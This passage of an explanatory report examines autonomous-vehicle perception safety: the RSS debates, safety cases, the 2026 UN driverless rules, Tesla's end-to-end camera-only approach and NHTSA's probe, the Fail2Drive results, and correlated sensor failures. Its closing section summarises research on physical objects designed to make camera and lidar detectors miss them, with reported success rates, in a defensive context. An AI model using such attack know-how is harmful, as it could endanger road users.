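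Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, made a different objection in the same discussion. Manheim had first written that cars following RSS would *have* accidents only if their sensors were wrong. Habryka replied that accidents could also happen if the road was slippery, the software misread the road layout despite accurate sensors, or an obstruction forced the car off the marked road. He argued that any formal analysis proves something about a simplified world, and that the whole difficulty is in applying the result to real roads.

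Habryka was right about the original sentence, and Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added conditions about pedestrians and freak events. Habryka at first said, incorrectly, that RSS does not mention pedestrians. He later accepted that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cover them, but called the treatment cursory.

After these corrections, Habryka and Manheim still disagreed about the theorem's value. Habryka cared whether anyone gets hurt and saw little value in proving who was responsible. Manheim replied that no car can prevent every crash that other people cause, so the sensible standard is the one for human drivers, which is to behave responsibly. He considered slippery roads a problem for conventional engineering. Both can be right, because the theorem concerns who is responsible for a crash and does not estimate how many crashes will happen.

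Researchers and engineers from companies including Intel, NVIDIA and Bosch reached a similar position at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in April 2024. According to *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), formal methods give a "context-dependent" proof, and describing that context is an open challenge. Participants doubted that anyone could formally model large neural networks, but reported successful experiments with verifying decision-making and path planning. They expected formal methods to be most useful for the monitors and safety layers around a learned component.

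### A safety case for perception

A safety case can include proofs, but it must also give evidence for their assumptions. For perception, this evidence is often in the wrong form. For example, one part of a safety case may set a limit on crashes per million miles, while another reports that a detector finds 87% of traffic lights, with nothing to connect the two figures.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a template for this connection. Its central idea is the *hazardous misperception pattern*, which pairs a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. A car waiting to turn left across traffic is one such situation, and failing to detect an oncoming car for several frames is a matching sequence. For each pattern, the template multiplies three upper limits:

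crash risk from the pattern ≤ exposure × misperception rate × crash rate

Exposure is how often the situation occurs. The misperception rate is how often the errors occur in that situation, and the crash rate is how often those errors lead to a crash. Engineers split the misperception rate by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, and relate it to the error rate in single frames, which they can test. Adding the risks from all the error patterns, plus an allowance for any not yet identified, gives a limit on the total risk.

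Every step above the test results is a deduction, so a reviewer can trace a crash figure back to the test frames that support it. The structure also suits software that changes often. When engineers retrain the detector, they need new frame-level error rates, but most of the argument stays the same.

### One branch: a stopped car ahead

In one pattern studied for the lidar detector PointPillars, a car limited to 40 km/h is braking gently for a stopped car ahead, and the detector then fails to report the stopped car.

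A few missed frames do no harm, because the tracker drops an object only after nine misses in a row. The researchers found by calculation and simulation that braking must then lapse for at least 0.48 seconds to make a crash unavoidable. This minimum applies in the worst case, when the lapse begins 19.65 m from the stopped car and the self-driving car accelerates throughout it. At ten frames a second, the lapse takes five more frames, so a crash becomes unavoidable only after at least 14 misses. The longest approach lasts 55 frames.

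The study measured how often PointPillars missed the car ahead in KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe in clear summer weather, and used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the miss rate. A scene counted as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 m.

| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
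| Upper limit on that rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |
| Largest plausible share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Weighting the two chances by the last row gives about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. The researchers assumed a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 m, and counted every sequence of 14 or more misses as a crash. The resulting limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

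A car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the limit allows one crash every 126 hours from this pattern alone. This crash limit rests on cautious assumptions, and the true rate could be far lower. Crowded scenes account for 89% of the crash limit, although the detector did slightly better in them. The upper limit on its error rate in those scenes is high because there were only 67 test frames. If more frames brought that error limit down to 6.7%, the crash limit would fall by a factor of more than eight. Engineers can thus use a safety case to decide which data to collect next.

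Other assumptions could make the risk look too low. For example, the calculation treats misses in different frames as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were missed this way, those cars alone would add ten times the total calculated risk.

Unfamiliar situations cause trouble in two places. First, the template treats any scene without a listed complicating condition as normal, so it counts an unlisted strange object as ordinary. The researchers plan to separate such cases. Second, because their example covers only one pattern, they leave the allowance for unidentified patterns unspecified. They suggest basing it on a list of American pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6%. But those are mostly crashes of human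 drivers, who do not forget a pedestrian's earlier positions when they change their mind about what they are seeing. Even a complete list of traffic situations could therefore miss some of an automated system's perception errors.

### What the standards ask about unknown hazards

Industry standards assume that developers will miss some hazards, and call for a continuing search. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design or performance is inadequate, such as when a detector misses an unusual obstacle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe its process. Developers identify hazards, set criteria for acceptable risk, and look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. They then test the known unsafe scenarios and explore for unknown ones. If the risk meets the criteria, they evaluate the remaining risk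 and may release the system. They keep looking for problems in operation and put each new one through the process again.

The standard is vague about how to do some of this. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that it does not include the concept of a sequence of errors, and they add such sequences to its model of causes. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar called the standard "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing machine learning.

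UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around the safety case. It sets no pass mark for crashes or test miles. Developers have to address long lists of possible hazards and explain any they leave out, and independent assessors check the argument. Developers also have to define *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements that would show, once the car is in service, that a claim in the safety case is false. An unknown hazard may then push an indicator outside its expected range before anyone understands the cause.

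ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, takes the same approach to the AI components of road vehicles. Developers must set safety requirements for each component, justify their choice of training and test data, argue that the remaining errors are acceptable, and monitor the component after release. None of these standards requires proof that no unknown hazards remain.

### The 2026 United Nations rules

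The United Nations has taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026, its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Two international agreements with different members govern vehicle standards, so the forum voted to adopt identical rules twice, once as UN Regulation 185 (listed in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs) and once as a Global Technical Regulation.

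Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the other main requirements: an audited safety management system for the product's lifetime, credible test environments, a data recorder, and continuous monitoring and reporting after release. The Global Technical Regulation also requires a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and real-world driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

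Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the forum's session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The law firm Sidley likewise notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft sets no single performance figure. This leaves room for different designs, but authorities will have to judge each safety argument on its merits. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules are a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

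UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month of the vote, but in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, Francois Guichard, secretary of the working party that prepared them, gave January 2027. The later date fits the six months that members of the older agreement normally have to object to a new regulation.

### Convincing but wrong

A safety case can persuade its readers without being sound. Its writers usually want to release the product, so they tend to look for evidence that supports release. Troubitsyna and colleagues describe a divide between researchers who treat the safety case as a model to analyse and others who treat it mainly as a way to communicate. A safety case written to communicate can be clear and well organized but still rest on a false assumption.

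This has caused deaths in aviation. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because those involved already assumed the aircraft was safe, given its long service record.

Supporters of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can find such mistakes, and the stopped-car example contains one. Its 11% limit for crowded scenes comes from a bell-curve approximation, which works badly with only three misses in 67 frames. An exact calculation at the same confidence level gives about 15%. That increase raises the chance of 14 misses so steeply that the ceiling on the crash rate becomes 16 times higher, or one crash every eight hours. A reviewer can discover this in an afternoon because the argument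 includes every number and shows how they were combined. But independence is not enough by itself, since the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser who supported it without checking it properly.

The other reply is that monitoring after release can correct what reviewers miss. Troubitsyna and colleagues want developers to update safety cases continually with data from the road, partly because the software changes so often. Reports from the road led Waymo to issue recalls and change its software for school buses and construction zones, but similar incidents followed. Monitoring also finds a hazard only after the car has met it, so near misses are especially valuable.

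Dietterich himself recommends this kind of monitoring, drawing on *Engineering a Safer World* by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She treats safety as something an organization has to maintain by detecting anomalies and near misses, diagnosing them and changing the design. Dietterich warns that the biggest threat is often budget cuts and staff turnover in the team that does this work. The audits in the UN rules give outsiders a chance to notice such cuts, if the audits examine what the team does with its findings as well as whether the team exists.

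## The case for learning the whole driving task

Most of the methods described so far rely on an explicit sensing state and are meant to make it more accurate or limit the harm from its errors. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, argues that a car drives better without one. In *end-to-end driving*, one trained model maps sensor readings to a driving path or commands, and engineers don't decide in advance which facts about the road perception should pass to planning.

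### What a list of objects leaves out

Tesla used to build separate perception and planning modules, partly because they were easier to debug. Elluswamy explained in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) that Tesla gave them up partly because the interface between them can be "very lossy" and makes it hard to pass uncertainty to the planner.

Suppose a dark shape on the road has a 10% chance of being a person lying down and is otherwise a patch of tar. A detector that reports only objects it rates above 50% omits the shape, so the planner keeps the car at the same speed. But if hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as slowing down for nothing, the car should slow down whenever the chance is above one in 10,000.

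Engineers can repair that loss by giving the planner the probability as well, but uncertainties that depend on each other are harder to pass on. If a camera picks up two shapes beside a hedge in low sun, one may be a child and the other a shadow, with no way to tell which is which. The list then gives each shape a 50% chance of being a child, and a planner that treats them separately will calculate a 25% chance that there is no child. PURSS avoids this mistake by giving the planner descriptions of whole scenes, but ten separate uncertainties of this kind produce 1,024 scenes. An end-to-end model doesn't have to list them.

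The theorem of Majumdar and colleagues partly supports the argument. Processing sensor readings can discard information about the road but cannot add any, so the best possible planner that receives only a list of objects can do no better than the best possible planner that receives the raw readings. The theorem does not establish how close a trained model comes to the best possible performance.

Elluswamy also argues that nobody can write good driving down as rules. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) gives the example of a puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether a car is coming and how far ahead the view is clear. In another example, a Tesla waited for chickens crossing the road but backed up and drove around geese that were standing still. The difference was visible in how the birds moved their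 legs, and Elluswamy doubts that anyone would want to build a "chicken leg detector".

Tesla chose these clips itself, and Elluswamy acknowledges the difficulty. Thirty seconds of video from eight cameras comes to about two billion tokens, the small pieces of data the network processes, and it has to reduce them to two numbers, for steering and acceleration. With so much input, the network can easily learn to rely on something that merely tends to accompany the right action.

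### One label, several designs

According to Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and a system trained this way can still have separate parts. Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* distinguishes "monolithic" designs from "modular" ones, in which several smaller networks learn together. The table compares four developers.

| Developer | What the system produces | Separate check on the path |
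|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Steering and acceleration, with objects, 3D geometry or written explanations on request | None mentioned in Elluswamy's 2025 talk |
| Wayve | The whole driving decision, from a single model | A "safety expert sub-system", with few public details |
| Waymo | Objects, learned features and a path | An AI-based layer that monitors every proposed path |
| Mobileye | A sensing state, then a path, from separate components | RSS |

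Wayve, a British start-up, argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo built a single-model prototype called EMMA, which used camera images to plan paths and identify objects and road features. It was weak at spatial reasoning and expensive to run. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that such a design is "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale".

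Dolgov agrees with Elluswamy that no fixed set of variables is enough to drive well. Waymo therefore passes on learned embeddings but keeps the division into objects. Engineers who know what was in a scene can then check whether the perception system found all of it, which they cannot do with a model that outputs only a path.

Waymo also wants protection while the car is moving. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The company calls its checking layer "non-negotiable" for driverless service at scale.

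### Driving with cameras alone

Tesla also differs from Waymo and Mobileye in its sensors. In mid-2021, it began to drop radar and use cameras alone. This choice is separate from end-to-end learning, which can use any sensor, but Tesla defends the two together. Cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car it sells, and a large fleet supplies the rare examples that a large network needs.

Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet produces up to 500 years of driving data a day, and Tesla has said the fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million a day. At that rate, something that happens once in a billion miles would happen somewhere in the fleet about every five days. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million autonomous miles by February 2026, which gave them less than a one-in-five chance of encountering such an event even once.

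Tesla's evidence does not justify its conclusion that its system "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". The cars send back only what a trigger marks as interesting, so an event that sets off no trigger never reaches the training data. Driving more miles also cannot supply information that the cameras fail to record.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that conflicting readings from different sensors confuse the software and create more risk than using a single type of sensor, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese news item. The earlier example of a camera and a lidar with correlated errors gives this argument some support, because adding the camera made the estimate worse.

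But the fault there lay in the weights, and end-to-end training is meant to learn such weights from data. It is odd to trust a network to choose between driving through a puddle and entering the oncoming lane, but not to learn when to rely on radar. Musk's best support is Mobileye's example of a network that learns to use its easier sensors first, but Mobileye's remedy is to train the channels separately and keep them all. And when the sun blinds a camera, there is little conflict to resolve, because the radar may be the only sensor providing useful data.

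Musk may also have seen value in radar. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the news site Electrek, Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. Musk overruled them but wrote privately that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, and that no radar was good enough yet.

The cost argument against lidar has weakened since then. 试驾备忘录 reports that lidars in China now cost on the order of a thousand yuan and appear in cars priced around 100,000 yuan (very roughly $14,000). Waymo values lidar for its speed and precision as well as its performance in bad weather. Dolgov said "milliseconds really matter" when someone steps out from behind a parked car.

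Elluswamy cites Tesla's figures as evidence that cameras are enough. In those figures, cars using the company's Full Self-Driving system (FSD) travel at least twice as far between collisions as manually driven cars. A human supervised most of the FSD miles, so the comparison measures driver and software together. Drivers can also switch the system off when the road looks difficult.

### The investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility

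On 17 October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs when its cameras' view deteriorates. When it closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

The alleged defect in FSD (Supervised), a driver-assistance system, is a failure to warn the driver when the cameras are degraded. Tesla added software to detect this, but in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is the problem in Dietterich's first premise, that a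 car has to detect when its perception is uncertain.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it says eliminates the effect of glare. Even if it does, the method would not clear fog or dust.

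NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, in which it will also examine six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, but it is not a finding of a defect.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how far away the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public. Tesla had until 12 August to reply, and on 5 December 试驾备忘录 still described the investigation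 as current.

The nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles show that FSD can lose its view of a vehicle ahead without warning the driver in time. They do not give a crash rate, because nobody has published how far FSD drove in fog or glare, and they do not show how many crashes radar would have prevented. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying every relevant crash in a uniform way, so the count may also be too low.

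A car with no driver has to respond to a degraded view by itself, for example by slowing down, so a better alert would not help it. Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). FSD V15, released in November, changes how the software controls speed in bad weather, though 试驾备忘录 offers only drivers' impressions of how well this works.

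### Unfamiliar scenes in simulation

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests how trained driving models cope with problems less familiar than dust and glare. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA situation, which the models could have encountered in training. The other has the same road, traffic and goal, but one thing is different, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. There are 17 types of change. Seven trained models and a rule-based program each drove the routes three times.

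| Model | Input | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
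| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| Rule-based program | True simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The trained models' success rates fell by 22.8% on average. The four best models coped well with irrelevant objects, such as a construction site in the next lane, and fairly well when they only had to slow down for something that looked unfamiliar. They did worst when they had to do something unusual, such as stop and wait at a completely blocked road. Their scores fell from nearly perfect to zero when the road was blocked by a wall, usually one printed with a picture of a road.

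Elluswamy's worry about misleading correlations seems justified here. Removing the cones but leaving the large warning sign cut PlanT's score at some construction sites from 100 to 0. Removing the sign cut TransFuser++'s score from 33 to 0. Both had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a familiar arrangement of equipment rather than a blocked lane.

The table does not show that hand-built boundaries are better, though. PlanT, which is not end-to-end from sensors, received a perfect list of objects and still had the largest drop, so a correct sensing state does not make up for a badly trained planner. The rule-based program's performance barely dropped, but the researchers had extended its rules to cover these very scenarios.

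TransFuser++ had the best success rate of the trained models on the changed routes, but even with lidar it hit obstacles that were clearly visible in its lidar data. These are research models trained on far less varied driving than Tesla's or Waymo's. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, and nobody has published a comparable paired test of a commercial system.

### What happens to the proof

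In one Fail2Drive crash that matters especially for formal guarantees, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its way at a blocked road, but planned to continue at full speed and hit it. The same model misjudged the orientation of badly parked cars but sometimes steered around them anyway. SimLingo, which can describe its decisions in words, often described a car or cyclist that did not exist when pedestrians were walking in its lane, and it collided in 87% of those runs.

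A model can therefore output a correct list of objects without using it to choose a path. It computes both the path and the list from the sensor readings, and training may improve both, but nothing ensures that the path is safe for the objects on the list. Elluswamy said that such extra outputs help engineers interpret the model and give "some guarantees" about safety. He also said that only the control actions matter in the end and that everything else is "auxiliary". In his 2026 talk he added that Tesla can attach reasoning during training and detach it when the car is driving. Such outputs can help engineers find faults, but they cannot stop the car.

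RSS needs explicit positions and speeds, and a rule that connects them to the brakes:

action = F(o) if RSS permits F(o) given H(o); otherwise, the proper response

Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 30 m/s, and H(o) estimates the gap at 60 m. With the values used earlier, RSS requires at least 79 m. If F(o) keeps the same speed, the rule replaces that action with braking. Without the rule, the car only displays or logs the 60 m estimate and keeps its speed.

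This arrangement keeps much of the benefit of end-to-end driving. The check can reject a path but never forces the car to go faster, so if the model slows down for a dark shape that is missing from the list, the car still slows down. But the proof again depends on the list being correct. If glare hides a vehicle from the whole network, F(o) and H(o) will probably both be wrong.

A developer can reduce that dependence by checking the path with a second perception system, as the override detectors described earlier do for obstacles. But such a system does not always come with a proof. Waymo's checking layer is itself AI-based, and so is the vision-language monitor that Marques and colleagues tested on SimLingo's paths in three types of Fail2Drive scene.

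The remaining option is to rely on testing instead of proof. Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest part of end-to-end driving, because a model can closely match recorded human driving and still drive badly. Tesla has trained another network to generate video for all eight cameras in response to the car's actions, so that engineers can replay an old failure with new software. In one replay he showed, the new software gave a pedestrian with a dog more room than the old version had. The generated scene was also missing a stop sign from the original, which Elluswamy said was not the important detail. He was probably right about that clip, but somebody has to judge whether the error matters in every scene the simulator gets slightly wrong.

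## Do cameras, radar and lidar fail independently?

Mobileye argues for separate sensing channels on the assumption that when one channel misses a danger, another will probably detect it. The company's limit on dangerous errors after a vote, 6cp², includes a factor c for how much more often two channels fail together than if their failures were independent. Meeting the 2017 target requires c to be no higher than about 1.7.

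The earlier calculation showed that even a small overlap between failures is too much. If each channel fails once in 100,000 hours and 1% of those failures coincide with a failure of a given other channel, c is 1,000 and the limit on dangerous errors is 600 times the target.

Testing each channel for 100,000 hours is unlikely to reveal this problem. Each channel fails about once in that time on average, and has a 37% chance of not failing at all. Even if c is 1,000, two channels fail together only once in 10 million hours, so 99% of 100,000-hour tests would contain no joint failure. To be 95% confident that c is below 1.7, engineers would need to observe about 180,000 failures of one channel, none of them shared with the other, which would take 18 billion hours.

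Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) reach the same conclusion by a different calculation in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They find that proving the dependence between channels is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system. Redundancy therefore saves test data only if engineers have another reason to believe the channels fail separately.

### Different physics, different errors

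Mobileye expects independent failures because the sensors work in different ways. Weast gives the examples of mud on a camera lens, which does not affect a radar, and large metal plates on the road, which can confuse a radar but not a camera. If cameras failed only in low sun and radars only near metal plates, the two would fail together only when those unrelated conditions coincided, and c would be close to 1.

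Sensors can also fail in different ways under the same conditions. Mobileye argues, for example, that fog makes a camera miss real objects but makes a lidar report false ones. *VaLID* (2024) offers some support from road data. It compared camera and lidar detectors on the KITTI dataset and found that their false detections had different and sometimes complementary patterns. The camera detectors also found some objects that the lidar detector missed.

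However, the fog argument is weaker for missed objects than for false ones. Fog also weakens a lidar's returns, so the lidar can miss a distant car while reporting false objects nearby. If the camera misses the same car and only the radar detects it, a two-out-of-three vote rejects the detection. Mobileye's later design avoids that particular vote by putting radar and lidar in one channel.

Bad conditions can also make failures coincide when nothing else connects them. Suppose both channels fail only in the worst 1% of driving hours, and fail independently within those hours. Each channel then fails once per 1,000 bad hours, and both fail together once per million bad hours. Averaged over all driving, that makes c equal to 100. In general, if the failures are spread evenly over some share of driving, c is 1 divided by that share. Keeping c below 1.7 would require a share of at least about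 60%, which seems unlikely for sensors that mostly fail in bad weather or poor light.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Separate channels also use separate neural networks, but these can make the same mistakes even when engineers train them separately. Gottschalk and colleagues tested this on small image sets unrelated to driving, which contained handwritten letters and tiny photographs of animals and machines. They trained pairs of networks and measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together.

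When networks were trained on the same images, their errors had a correlation of about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Giving each network its own training images lowered these to about 0.58 and 0.66. Changing the network's design or its starting values made almost no difference. With separate training images, each network misread about 10% of the letters, so a correlation of 0.58 means that when one network misread a letter, the other also misread it about 62% of the time.

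The two networks' errors are correlated partly because some images are hard for any network. To allow for this, the researchers sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation fell to around 0.25 among the most uncertain images. It was close to 1 where both networks were confident, perhaps partly because some images are mislabelled, so both networks are marked wrong. Confident shared errors are the worst kind for a car because nothing prompts it to slow down.

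The researchers also tried training networks to avoid each other's mistakes. A strong enough penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, leaving the correlation around 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point.

Different views of the same object helped more. In this experiment, each of five networks classified three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a rough substitute for different sensors. The average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. At least three of the five networks were right 82% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors had been independent.

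Gottschalk and colleagues state that these findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more than two views of a digit. But the failures of a car's sensors would have to be far less correlated than those of the networks in these experiments. For rare failures, the correlation is roughly the chance that one channel fails when another does, so the opening example, where c is 1,000, has a correlation of only 0.01. The researchers call such a correlation extremely weak. They calculate that, in their most favourable case, showing that a perception system is safer than human drivers takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems would reduce that to about 52 million, but two with a correlation of 0.01 would need about 37 billion.

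### Camera and lidar misses on real roads

In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Cao, Jaber and colleagues ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same real road recordings and noted which of them found each labelled object. Their main results cover 187,544 objects in nuScenes, a public dataset recorded with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. The first three columns of percentages below are calculated from their counts. The last two columns show the value expected if the two detectors missed objects independently, and how strongly their misses are correlated.

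| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

The miss rates are high partly because the test scores each frame separately and counts a badly placed bounding box as a miss. Many of these errors would therefore not endanger anyone.

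Adding lidar to the camera cuts the share of missed objects within 10 m from 18.7% to 5.2%. But at every distance, the two detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their failures were independent, and the correlation grows with distance. Distance and size affect both sensors. Both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians who reflected few laser points. Some objects, however, suit one sensor much better than the other. The camera detected and the lidar missed 16.8% of traffic cones, compared with only 2.9% of trucks.

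Reading c directly from the table can be misleading, because c cannot be large when misses are common. Within 10 m, c is 5.2 divided by 2.9, or about 1.8, which is only just above Mobileye's limit. But with a camera that misses 18.7% of objects, c could not exceed 5.3 even if the camera also missed every object the lidar missed.

Mobileye wants failures to be thousands of times rarer, and the main uncertainty is how strongly they would depend on each other at that rate. If c stayed at 1.8, three such subsystems would come close to the 2017 target. If the correlation stayed at 0.16, c would be about 16,000 and the limit would be roughly one dangerous error per 100,000 hours, only half the limit for a single subsystem. The measurements are compatible with both outcomes because they provide little information about the rare cases that remain after engineers have fixed the common ones.

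Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that their results depend on which two detectors are used. They had no radar and did not analyse weather or lighting, so their data do not test Mobileye's argument about fog or show how much a radar would add. Both detectors probably learned from the same recordings, and the experiments with letters suggest that separate training data would reduce the overlap.

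### Causes that several sensors share

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, classify camera, lidar and radar faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They consider it reasonable to assume that the sensors fail independently in some isolated conditions, such as when sunlight blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distance, but warn that this assumption can be wrong for calibration, software and combined faults.

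The software uses calibration data to work out where each sensor is and which way it points. Vibration, heat or a knock can shift a sensor and make this data wrong, even though the sensor still works normally. A rotation of 1° shifts the measured position of an object 100 m away sideways by about 1.7 m, or half a lane. If a camera and a lidar share a roof mount that has twisted, both may show a vehicle on the hard shoulder when it is actually stopped in the lane. Their agreement would then give false reassurance, as with the correlated distance errors in the earlier worked example.

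Timing faults, which Possenti and colleagues count as software faults, can have a similar effect. At 30 m/s, a reading that arrives a tenth of a second late without a correct timestamp makes a stationary object appear 3 m further away than it is. If all the sensors share one clock, they can all have this error at once. Software can also freeze and keep delivering an old image that looks normal.

Combined faults are harder to diagnose than single ones. For example, a sensor may already have shifted on its mount when fog reduces the number of laser returns. The combined effect can look like ordinary clutter, so a detector designed for one fault at a time may miss it.

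Separate channels avoid some of these problems. A camera channel that works alone does not need the lidar's position, while a design that merges raw data does. But two channels on one car may still share a mount, a clock, a power supply, a map or an estimate of the car's own movement. Engineers can list these shared parts and duplicate many of them, so this kind of dependence is easier to reduce than dependence caused by distance or weather.

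The classification does not show how often these faults occur. Possenti and colleagues released software that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded sensor data, but they illustrate the effects on one frame per sensor and give no failure rates. They derived the combined faults by pairing single ones, not from recorded incidents. They list rain or snow as affecting all three sensors because each type is vulnerable, which does not mean that one shower will disable all three together.

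### Objects designed to fool both sensors

An attacker can try to make different sensors fail together, even if their accidental failures are independent. *Invisible for both camera and LiDAR*, a 2021 paper cited by Nascimento and colleagues, examined physical attacks on perception systems that combine data from the two sensors.

More recent work has made such attacks look more practical. According to *Agent-OBJ* (2026), many earlier attacks on fused perception assumed unrealistic access to the software's inner workings or interfered with only one sensor. Its own experiments used objects designed with only the confidence scores that camera and fusion detectors output. The paper describes these objects as physically plausible, effective against several perception systems and stable from different viewpoints.

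Success rates vary with the equipment and with what the attacker can control. *OBJVanish* (2025), which concerns lidar alone, reports that two older methods that alter the lidar's data directly succeeded in 62.9% and 64.2% of simulated tests. Altering the data this way is difficult on a real car. The paper also demonstrates a physical object that a lidar detector missed. Attacks succeeded less often as the number of laser beams rose from 32 to 128, so a denser lidar offers some protection. These results come from research detectors and do not show how often an attack would make a commercial car crash.

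Defences seem less developed than attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on perception, calls those on multi-sensor fusion an "emerging threat". One defence it cites recognizes objects designed to deceive lidar, but it protects only that sensor. Keeping sensors in separate channels helps against an attack on one of them, because *Agent-OBJ* points to evidence that interference with one sensor's data can spoil a fused result. Separate channels help less against an object that both the camera and the lidar miss, because a two-out-of-three vote again overrules the radar. A car that brakes whenever any channel reports a danger would stop in response to the radar, but it would also have more false alarms. A detector based on fixed geometric rules, like the one in *Perception Simplex*, should also be harder to deceive if the object still reflects laser light, because it does not need to recognize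 the object.

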